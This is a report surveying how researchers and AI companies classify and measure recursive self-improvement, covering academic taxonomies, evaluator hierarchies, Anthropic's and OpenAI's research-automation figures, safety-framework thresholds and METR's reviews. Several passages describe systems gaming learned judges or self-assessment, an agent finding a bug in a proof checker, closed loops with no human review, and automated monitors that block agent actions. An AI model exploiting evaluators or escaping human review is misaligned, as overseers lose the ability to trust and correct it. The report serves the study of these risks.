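Forethought's software loop would include AlphaEvolve's kernels, AlphaZero's games and a better-organised team of agents. DeepMind's scheme classes these separately, as designs, data and cooperation. The three tend to have different bottlenecks. Designs need experiments, data needs reliable checks, and cooperation needs agents that differ in useful ways.

The scheme also draws attention to improvement that leaves every model unchanged. Suppose a company's agents share a library of notes and tools that doubles in size in a month and helps them complete more work. An overseer who compared the weights and training code before and after would find no difference. The overseer would also find no difference if the agents only divided their work better, which is ecosystem-wide improvement on the scale of one company.

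A drawback of the scheme is that it puts chips and code under one type. The September 2026 version of the report first lists code, hardware, data and division of labour as four kinds of improvement, then groups code with hardware because both have blueprints. But chips also have to be manufactured, so improvements to them spread more slowly. A developer can install a kernel that is 5 per cent faster on all its chips within days. If the developer replaces a fifth of its chips each year, a chip design that is 5 per cent faster raises total speed by only about 1 per cent in the first year, and that year begins only once the chip has been designed and made. A forecaster who used one growth rate for genetic RSI would therefore be wrong about chips, code or both.

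None of the three types covers an increase in the number of chips, because building more chips from the same blueprint does not improve a design, add knowledge or change the division of labour. Genewein and colleagues discuss chip numbers mainly under scaling, which they treat as a separate route from recursive improvement, even though AI revenue can help pay for the chips.

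## How machine-learning surveys sort self-improving systems

Forethought, the economists and DeepMind's researchers each began with an idea of how AI could speed up its own development and then looked for examples. Machine-learning surveys instead start with papers about methods that already run and sort them into categories. They therefore have very fine categories in areas where researchers publish a lot, and almost none elsewhere.

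### From training cycles to agents

In *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models*, Tao, Lin and colleagues (2024) divided self-improvement into four repeating phases. They suspected that adding more real-world data would not keep raising performance, given that Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on 15 trillion tokens. They saw AlphaZero's self-play as a possible alternative.

In the first phase, experience acquisition, the model attempts tasks and receives feedback. Refinement then discards or repairs the bad attempts. Updating changes either the weights or only the text the model reads before answering, and evaluation measures the result and sets the next objective. STaR, a 2022 method, goes through most of this cycle. A model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers, the training code keeps the reasoning that led to a right answer, and the model trains on it.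 The new version then tries again.

*METEOR* (2024) lists systems that specialise in one phase. Self-Align generates training examples with guidance from more than 20 domains, Self-Talk evaluates conversations by how many sub-goals they complete, ReST retrains a model on a mixture of old and new data, and ChatEval uses debate to assess a model's answers. The phases show which step a paper improves, but they are less useful for telling types of self-improvement apart because a complete system needs all four.

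By 2025 much of the research had moved from models to agents. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, describe an agent system as

$$\Pi = (\Gamma, \{\psi_i\}, \{C_i\}, \{W_i\})$$

where $\psi_i$ are the language models, $C_i$ is the context each one reads (its prompt and memory), and $W_i$ are its tools. $\Gamma$ is the architecture, which here means the control flow of the agent or team, not the structure of a neural network. Self-evolution turns $\Pi$ into a new system $\Pi'$ on the basis of what the agent did and the feedback it received.

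They then ask what changes, when, how and where. "When" separates changes during a task from changes between tasks. "How" distinguishes learning from rewards, learning from demonstrations, and keeping a population of variants that compete. "Where" separates general-purpose agents from those built for one field, such as medicine. The answers to "what" correspond to the four parts of $\Pi$:

| Part | Example | What the system does |
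|---|---|---|
| Model | Self-Challenging Agent | Writes coding tasks, solves them and trains on the successes |
| Context | Mem0 | Adds, merges and deletes facts in a long-term memory |
| Tools | Voyager | Builds a library of reusable skills while playing Minecraft |
| Architecture | MAS-Zero | Assembles a new team of agents for each problem |

Under Gao and colleagues' definition, a change to an agent qualifies only if it comes from the agent's own experience and persists, and if the agent takes some initiative in exploring or learning. This excludes standard distillation, in which a small model trains on a large model's answers regardless of what the small model has been getting wrong. Few systems would meet the definition, so Gao and colleagues do not apply it strictly and also cover "proto-evolution", an early form that includes repeated rounds of training on a model's own answers.

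The survey marks the Darwin Gödel Machine as changing its prompt and architecture but not as creating tools, although one of the system's edits added a tool for viewing part of a file. These categories can overlap in an agent made of ordinary code, because the same edit can add a tool and change the control flow. AlphaEvolve is marked for prompt, tools and architecture. The scheme has no category for the kernel AlphaEvolve produced to speed up Gemini's training, because the kernel is not part of the agent, so a reader who relied on the scheme could miss the result that matters most for AI development.

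*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on the loop around the agent. The agent system takes inputs and acts in an environment, and an optimiser uses the feedback to revise the system. The survey sorts optimisation methods into single-agent, multi-agent and domain-specific branches. Mem0 fits the single-agent branch. Multi-Agent System Search fits the multi-agent branch because it tunes each agent's instructions and then the pattern of communication between agents. SHARP, a later system that revises a readable set of rules for financial trading agents, would be domain-specific.

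Fang and colleagues also divide the field's history into four stages. Developers first trained a model and froze it, then updated models after release, then had several agents exchange messages, and finally let groups of agents revise their own prompts, memories, tools and ways of collaborating. They acknowledge that full self-evolution remains a long-term goal. The stages work better as a history of research interests than as steps every system must take, since a single agent can rewrite itself without joining a team.

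*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* also proposes three ranked laws, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A self-evolving agent must stay safe while it changes, then preserve or improve its performance on existing tasks, and only then evolve. Read literally, the second law would forbid a practice of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps some agents that score worse than their parents because a weak agent can have strong descendants. The practice would be allowed if the law covered only the version that people are using.

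### Four objects of improvement

Chen and colleagues cover more ground in their July 2026 survey, which includes automated AI research as well as agents and training. They searched for papers from 2024 to 2026 in seven areas and kept 871, then added 379 on topics that the first search had covered poorly. They sort the total of 1,250 by what the system improves:

| What improves | Example | Papers | Share |
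|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in deployment | Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its scaffolding | 393 | 31% |
| The model, through training | Absolute Zero, which learns from tasks it sets itself | 340 | 27% |
| The evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves agents and their evaluators together | 318 | 25% |
| The research process | The AI Scientist, which takes a paper from idea to automated review | 139 | 11% |
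| None (theory, limits and safety) | | 60 | 5% |

The deployment category is broad enough to include both a chatbot that fixes an error in its draft and an agent that rewrites its own code. Chen and colleagues order the methods in this category by how long the change lasts. A revised answer disappears when the task ends, an update to the weights during use may last for a session, and edits to scaffolding can accumulate indefinitely.

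Accumulating procedures does not necessarily make an agent better, though. On the SkillsBench benchmark, human-written procedures raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while procedures written by language models gave no measurable gain. Several later systems try to close this gap by testing and revising the procedures.

The most original part of the survey is that it treats the evaluator as something to improve. Earlier schemes generally treated tests and judges as equipment a loop needs. Chen and colleagues give them their own category because a loop can only follow the signal it receives, and because researchers now improve judges with the same methods they use to improve models.

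### Three degrees of loop closure

Their other axis, loop closure, describes who validates an improvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal guides the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

Four objects and three degrees make a grid of twelve cells. Chen and colleagues place nearly all the papers in the middle row, where a human is on the loop. The closed row has few papers in any column, and the fewest towards the research process. The cell they consider most consequential, in which a system rewrites its own definition of "better" with nobody reviewing it, is nearly empty. They illustrate the grid with representative systems instead of counting the papers in each cell, so these comparisons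 are less precise than the totals in the table.

Among the published systems reviewed, A-Evolve-Training comes closest to a closed loop in AI development. It ran the whole post-training process of a 30-billion-weight model for several weeks with no human in the loop. Over four rounds it proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The final model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed 8th of about 4,000.

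Partway through, the system's internal test score kept setting records while the external score stayed flat. The system detected this and began to count a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. This is impressive because a loop that relies on a broken measure normally keeps optimizing for it. But the system still had an external score for comparison, and people had chosen its objective and the range of changes it could try.

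The degree of closure also depends on where an analyst draws the boundary of the loop. A SPADE training run looks closed because nobody reviews the tasks, but if the loop includes the decision to release the model, a person is on the loop. The middle row is also ambiguous, because it covers both an engineer who checks results every hour and a manager who looks once before release. Regulators who wanted to use these labels would have to specify how often people review and what they can stop.

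### Bounded refinement and open-ended RSI

Chen and colleagues say their central distinction is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended RSI. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended RSI changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external evaluator. Gong and colleagues draw a similar line at the point where a system starts to modify the procedures behind its later changes, but they don't require the external evaluator to be absent.

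Under this division, the Darwin Gödel Machine is bounded, even though it rewrites its own code, because researchers chose a fixed benchmark for it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is closer to open-ended. Its designers argued that a fixed test stops being useful as agents improve, so they let the evaluators change too.

A bounded process can still have a large effect. For example, an agent guided by a fixed speed test could find a kernel that halves the cost of training. Chen and colleagues make the related point that the theoretical limits on self-improvement apply to systems that have to continue without new outside information or resources. Those limits are a poor guide to how far bounded improvement can go when people keep directing it.

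The division is also narrower than most uses of RSI, including the one in this report. An AI company could set fixed tests and review every release, and each model could still make the company better at building the next. Chen and colleagues would class that as bounded improvement under human direction, though an economist might see a strong feedback loop.

### The hierarchy of evaluators

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far a loop can trust them:

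1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, accept only results that follow from stated rules.
2. Execution feedback comes from running something, as when a program passes its tests. It is reliable but incomplete, because a wrong program can pass.
3. Learned judges, such as reward models, are only as good as what they have learned, and a system can learn to exploit them.
4. Self-assessment relies on the model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers. It is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game.

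Even formal verifiers can have bugs. In DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference, an agent found one in the proof checker, so the guarantee covers the logic but not necessarily the software that implements it. Execution feedback can also measure the wrong thing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the target task.

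The survey's main empirical claim is that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest at the top of this ranking and weakest at the bottom. AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, depend on programs that score candidates. At the bottom, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models mostly could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse.

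In another study, the Mirror Loop, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, but it rose again after one outside check in the third round. This rise suggests that the models had got stuck rather than finished, although new information can also fall because a good answer needs fewer revisions.

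A small calculation shows why self-assessment can help at first. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability $p$. Training rewards an answer when it agrees with a second answer from the same model. A right answer then earns an average reward of $p$ and a wrong one $1-p$. If each round multiplies an answer's probability by its average reward and rescales,

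$$p' = \frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

If the model starts with a 0.6 probability of answering a question correctly, that probability rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 over three rounds, while a starting probability of 0.4 falls to 0.31, 0.16 and 0.04. On a test with 70 questions of the first type and 30 of the second, accuracy climbs from 54 per cent to nearly 70 and then stops, because the model has become confidently wrong on the other 30. An outside checker that rewarded only right answers would have raised the probability of a correct answer on all 100 questions.

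This is a simple case of what Chen and colleagues call a self-confirming loop. It is also consistent with some successes that the ranking alone might cast doubt on. Chen and colleagues cite Self-Verified Distillation, which improved a model in mathematics, science and coding using unlabelled questions and the model's own checks.

A strong evaluator doesn't guarantee success either. In one study of training on code, the reward came from a check that marked each solution right or wrong, so there was no learned judge to fool. The model's first-try success rate rose but still collapsed later, sometimes to near zero. The researcher traced the collapse to the training dynamics.

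Another reason to be careful with the claim is that programming and mathematics, which have the best checkers, are also the subjects in which researchers can most easily demonstrate a gain. Improvement in essay writing could be real but hard to prove. A fairer test would train the same model on the same coding problems three times, once each with program tests, a learned judge and the model's own confidence as the signal. Chen and colleagues describe their claim as a qualitative pattern and not a measured law, which seems right.

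The ranking helps explain which research work people still do. A program can often check the results of an experiment, but usually not whether the experiment was worth running. SoundnessBench tests part of this judgement with 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference. Twelve frontier models consistently overestimated how sound the proposals were.

### What the two axes leave out

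Chen and colleagues say that their grid takes the objective of improvement as given. It can record who checks whether a system got better at a task, but not whether the task is still worth doing. They call the resulting failure "frame lock-in", in which even a loop with an honest evaluator and varied data can keep improving at a task that no longer matters. Self-confirming loops and shrinking variety show up in metrics the system already tracks, but detecting frame lock-in requires criteria from outside the loop.

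They suggest testing for it by giving a system an outdated objective and seeing whether the system notices, or by measuring how much evidence the system needs before it gives up a line of work whose score is still rising. No such benchmark existed when they wrote.

The grid also doesn't record a system's history. If an agent improves its answers, then its evaluator, then its research method, it occupies three cells, but the grid doesn't show that one improvement led to the next. The survey describes a company pipeline that repeatedly trained a model on people's preferences. The model kept what it had learned, but the pipeline gained no information about how to run the next round, a failure called "scientific amnesia". On the grid, this pipeline looks like ordinary training-time improvement.

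### How far to trust the paper counts

The 1,250 papers are a sample from arXiv, where most AI researchers post their work. Of these, 379 were added to an original 871 through searches for evaluators, training during use, and self-play without outside data, which raised those topics' share of the total. Automated research makes up 11 per cent of the total, but its share of the original 871 was 16 per cent if none of the additions concerned it. About one in seven of the added papers was off topic. Chen and colleagues left these in the counts but cite none of them as evidence.

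Keyword rules assigned most papers to categories based on their titles and abstracts, and one person made the corrections. Chen and colleagues published every assignment so that others can check them. Because 74 per cent of the papers are from 2026, the sample is a more reliable guide to what researchers are working on than to which methods will last.

A stricter definition gives a very different count. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 173 records in their own search and judged 114 eligible after reading the full texts. Of the 90 RSI studies among them, 90 per cent meet a loose standard by testing the final system on something beyond the tasks used to develop it, but only 60 per cent test it on tasks that played no part in selecting changes. Abstracts often omit such details, so a survey that classifies papers by abstract can show what researchers work on but not how good their evidence is.

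### Nine design dimensions

A scheme from October 2026 divides the methods much more finely. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, argue that two agents can both edit their own code and still have little in common. They describe each method by nine choices in four groups:

| Group | Dimension | Contrasting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | What changes | SEAL updates a model's weights; A-MEM updates stored notes |
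| Organisation | Who forms the change | SEAL's model writes its own training material; GEPA uses a separate optimiser to revise instructions |
| | Which earlier versions it uses | The Darwin Gödel Machine edits one parent; the Mendel Gödel Machine also compares another lineage |
| Schedule and scope | Before or during use | SkillAdam revises skills before testing; ReasoningBank learns during use |
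| | How often | ReasoningBank updates after a task; SkillAdam after a batch |
| | Range of reuse | The Darwin Gödel Machine seeks a general coding agent; SkillAdam refines skills for particular tasks |
| Feedback and selection | Where feedback comes from | The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmarks and tests; SIFT adds a language model's comparisons |
| | Form of feedback | GEPA compares candidates by score but uses detailed execution records to write revisions |
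| | Rule for keeping a change | RRSI weighs gains against cost and noise; A-MEM keeps new notes without a performance test |

The most useful distinction is between the feedback that guides a change and the rule for deciding whether to keep it. Chen and colleagues put both under the evaluator, and Gao and colleagues treat feedback as part of "how". Zhou and colleagues show why the difference matters with an agent whose searches for recent papers keep failing. The agent reads its logs and finds that they omit the search settings, so it edits its code to record them. The next search still fails, but the new log shows that the agent used a date format the tool does not accept, which it fixes in the following round.

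The first edit made the repair possible without raising the score. A system that keeps a change only when the score rises would have discarded that edit and might never have found the fault. So an evaluator can measure performance perfectly and still block an improvement in the agent's ability to improve itself. Accepting every change would avoid this but also let in useless and harmful ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest crediting edits that help with later diagnosis, though someone would still have to work out how to measure that help.

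The finer scheme includes people mainly as one possible source of feedback, so it does not record whether anyone reviews a change before release. It also classifies both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents under code, although Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. Yampolskiy's levels are cruder, but they were designed to make that distinction.

Gaps also mean less in a scheme this detailed. Choosing one option from each dimension gives about 194,000 combinations, far more than there are papers. A gap in a twelve-cell grid may reveal something about the field, but almost every gap here exists because nobody has had a reason to try that combination. Zhou and colleagues want researchers to look through the gaps for ideas, which is a reasonable use for them.

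### Why chips, money and speed are missing

Chen and colleagues offer several hypotheses for the uneven coverage. Programs and mathematics are easy to check, so experiments on them are quick to run and publish. An academic with a modest budget for model access can study how a chatbot revises its answers, but training experiments need graphics processors, and automated research at the frontier needs a large company's computing power.

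Researchers also adopt methods that are easy to copy. In on-policy self-distillation, a model that can see a solution teaches a copy of itself that does not have the solution. The survey includes 56 papers on this method, which was not a distinct area of research eighteen months earlier. But researchers long treated evaluation as a supporting part of other papers, and work on theory and governance does not produce benchmark records or products.

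How a survey defines its scope matters at least as much. Gao and colleagues' formula for an agent includes models, context, tools and control flow, but not the chips they run on. Fang and colleagues' loop includes an optimiser but no customer. These surveys can cover chips when an agent designs one, and Chen and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve's work on a circuit. But a company that spends its AI revenue on another data centre has not invented a method, and it is unlikely to write a machine-learning paper that a survey could cover.

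Computing power appears mostly as a resource that methods use up. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 ways to use extra computing on answers, in which the largest gain was 7.1 points and took roughly 20 times the computing. The comparison helps developers choose a method, but the paper was not designed to provide the financial data needed to estimate whether better answers would earn enough to pay for the computing and then for more chips.

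Speed is missing for a similar reason. A typical paper reports how much a system's score rose over a run. To measure the rate of AI progress, researchers would need to follow a whole company or field for years and record how long each advance took, how many people worked on it and how much computing power they used. The companies closest to automating their research hold most of that information and publish little of it, so the 139 papers on automated research could include almost nothing from them.

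## How AI companies divide and measure the automation of their own research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. They mostly sort this work by the kind of task and by how much an AI does without help, rather than by which part of an AI system improves. An agent that cleans training data and one that speeds up a kernel can get the same rating, although most machine-learning surveys would put them in different categories. The companies probably use this approach partly because the type of task and the amount of human help are easier to record than the resulting improvement. A company knows who wrote a piece of code and how often an engineer stepped in, but it may not learn how much the code helped until it has trained a model with it.

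### Anthropic's stages of delegation

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, divides the development of a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. The essay also divides the company's history, and its possible future, into five stages:

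| Period | Stage | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Building the first Claude | Very little; people write the code and documents |
| 2023–2025 | Chatbots | Writes short pieces of code that people copy into their editors |
| 2025–2026 | Coding agents | Writes and edits code itself, sometimes whole files |
| Mid-2026 | Autonomous agents | Runs code and hands hours of work to other agents |
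| No date | Closing the loop | Builds and trains models |

AI does more of the work at each stage, but the stages don't distinguish between work on architecture, data and scaffolding. Anthropic reserves the term RSI for the last stage, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. This definition describes a form of successor training and is much stricter than one that also counts AI helping human researchers.

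Anthropic also uses a second scale, based on how employees gain responsibility. New employees fix problems that others have identified, such as a broken button. More experienced employees are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and choose the method. The most senior people decide which problems the team should work on. Anthropic says Claude can now choose its own methods in engineering and can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about goals in both engineering and research.

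### How Anthropic obtained its figures

Anthropic uses an attribution system to estimate that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines entering its production code. The system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include code generated by other software, so people typed only part of the remainder. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

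The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers, provided the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. Others at METR disagree.

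An invented example shows how eight times the code could mean about twice the research. Suppose research output depends on code $c$ and other work $w$ as

$$\text{output} = c^{1/3}\,w^{2/3}$$

If $c$ rises eightfold and $w$ stays the same, output doubles. If half of the new code is padding, useful code rises only fourfold and output about 1.6-fold. The result also depends on the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

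Anthropic runs the same code-optimization test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

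The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. For comparison, AlphaEvolve's improved kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The test is better evidence of how much Claude improved in a year, because every model started from the same code. The task also has an exact score, and automated search tends to do best on such tasks.

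Anthropic's most ambitious example is a research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The lower reference point is the score $s_w$ that the weak supervisor gets by itself. The upper one, $s_c$, is what the strong model gets after training on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to a score of $s$ recovers this share of the gap:

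$$\frac{s-s_w}{s_c-s_w}$$

Two human researchers took roughly a week to recover about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's score and the ceiling. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran all the experiments, and shared their findings with one another. If the weak model scored 60 and the ceiling were 80, recovering 23 per cent would mean a score of 64.6, and recovering 97 per cent would mean 79.4.

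The agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working a 40-hour week would have put in about 80 hours, so the agents had around ten times as long. This is a reasonable use of cheap labour that can run in parallel, but it makes the result weak evidence about who does better research per hour. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This last limitation matters most for a claim about AI development, because a technique that works only on small models does not improve the next large one.

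Anthropic also tried to measure Claude's judgement. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview.

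At these moments, the researcher was already known to have chosen badly. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The test suggests that newer models would help Anthropic's researchers avoid more of their mistakes, if the researchers could tell when to take the advice, but it does not show that Claude has better judgement than they do.

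### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which has also proposed a detailed list of AI research tasks so that companies can describe their work in the same terms. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the main levels. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3 it collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

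The levels apply to tasks, not models, so the same version of Claude can be at AL4 on one task and AL3 on another. Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, to see what people and agents had been doing, and used its own models to rate the work. By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March.) More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

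Under this scale, Claude "leads" the work even when a person chooses the problem, writes a one-sentence request and checks the result. The index therefore shows that people hand over larger pieces of work than they did in February, but it can rise a long way without Claude deciding anything about the direction of research.

The percentage of work that AI leads also depends on how an analyst counts work. Suppose Claude leads 26 of a team's 100 tasks, and those 26 are short jobs that used to take up a tenth of the team's time. Claude then leads 26 per cent of the tasks but only 10 per cent of the work measured in hours. Neither figure measures how much of the team's progress came from those tasks.

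Using Claude as a rater adds further uncertainty, because a newer model might rate the same records differently, and a model might be too generous about another copy's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, and that companies have no standard method for producing comparable figures. A slightly lenient rater would not explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent. Smaller changes in later editions, which Anthropic plans to publish regularly, will be harder to interpret unless people re-rate a sample by hand.

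According to the same post, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor screened every action before an agent could carry it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the month's billion or more. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reached a person. Engineers also supervise their own agents, so human review isn't limited to these 50 cases, but people still see very few of the individual actions, even in work that isn't fully autonomous.

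Anthropic also measured how much of the computing power it uses for AI research goes to safety work. In one week of July, the share was about 6 per cent overall and about 12 per cent within AI-led research. Anthropic meant these figures to be conservative, so it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

### OpenAI's intern and its automated researcher

OpenAI describes its progress through job titles. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by the company's own measurements it has reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI expects an intern to work "under human direction" on research tasks that people have already clearly defined, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher would set its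 own questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision than the intern.

Both goals describe a degree of independence, so they do not specify which improvements the system must make. An intern that speeds up training code, one that finds better data, and one that works only on safety would all qualify.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone intervened at least once. The analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which may make the agents look more or less successful than they are.

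The intervention figure is one of the more informative that any company has published, because it shows how far an agent gets before it needs help. It would be more informative if it also captured the kind of help, since confirming a file name and pointing out that the whole experiment tests the wrong thing each count as one intervention. The intern goal also includes tasks several times longer than eight hours, so the agents probably meet it with a good deal of steering, which OpenAI's phrase "under human direction" allows.

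By mid-August the median user of agents in OpenAI's research organisation was spending more than $600 a day on them at customer prices, and the 90th-percentile user more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. If three agents each spend eight hours on the same idea and fail, they still add three days to the total.

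OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Writing code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the output.

That result fits the common view that people still choose the direction of research, but OpenAI's measure exaggerates their role because it counts tokens, and planning produces few of them. Deciding to abandon a project can take one sentence, even though its code may run to thousands of lines. Even if agents made half of the important decisions, high-level planning could still be a small part of their output. Counting decisions and recording who made each one would be a better test.

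The evidence on technical help is easier to interpret because a second source supports it. Researchers post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and a team that used to hold regular sessions to help them with their experiments no longer does. An agent has probably removed a bottleneck here. The number of experiments per researcher who runs them also reached a new high in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so this figure does not show how much of the increase came from agents.

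### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a safety framework, a public policy that describes dangerous abilities and what the company will do when a model has them. All three list AI research among these abilities. The table paraphrases the thresholds in the versions that OpenAI published in April 2025, Google DeepMind in September 2025 and Anthropic in May 2025.

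| Company | Thresholds based on whose work AI can do | Thresholds based on speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical can also mean a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI has helped to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
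| Anthropic | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Can dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute |

Like the published figures, these thresholds do not depend on the channel of improvement. They differ in how much help a model must provide to cross them and in when a company could know that it has.

A company can test whether a model does a junior researcher's job before it releases the model or relies on it, but the job changes over time. Once agents write most of the code, a junior researcher's work consists largely of whatever the agents can't do, so a model could keep failing the test while speeding up everything else.

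The speed of research progress is closer to what makes automation dangerous, and it includes the combined effect of many tools. But a company has to watch for months before it can distinguish a faster trend from a lucky release, and by then it has already been using the model. It also has to rule out other causes, such as more chips or staff. Under Google DeepMind's wording, a company must determine whether AI contributed to the acceleration, which requires estimating what would have happened without AI.

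The speed thresholds also differ widely. OpenAI's example of a generation in a fifth of the time was four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now tests for dramatic acceleration by whether the pace has doubled, so a generation in ten weeks would be enough. A laboratory could therefore be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

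OpenAI's research goals do not match its thresholds either. The intern goal concerns tasks that last a few days, while the High level concerns how much every researcher benefits. A model could complete many such tasks without being as useful as a mid-career engineer, because the engineer also notices when a task makes no sense.

A threshold that applies to one model may slow research less than it appears. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of graphics processors assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent the following week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. The restriction still served its purpose, since the risk came from Astra. A limit meant to slow AI research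 as a whole would have to cover the computing power or the other models too.

### METR's objection about partial automation

In February 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who used Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. The survey was small, its framing and answer options were poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work.

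METR's more important objection was that the argument did not account for substantial acceleration before full automation. Suppose agents do four-fifths of a research project ten times faster than people, and people do the remaining fifth at the old speed. The project then takes 28 per cent of the original time, so research is about 3.6 times as fast. A safety case based only on whether a model can replace researchers would miss this speedup, because people still do part of the work.

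METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its reasons came from outside the Risk Report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated an important field. Before publishing, METR wrote a second review accounting for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still contains the objection about acceleration, so those changes did not resolve it.

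Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, did address acceleration. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, but it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

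On the same day, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, the source of the earlier estimate that the company had made about two years of progress in one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation includes unreleased models, so an outsider with only the public models would have had less evidence of a change.

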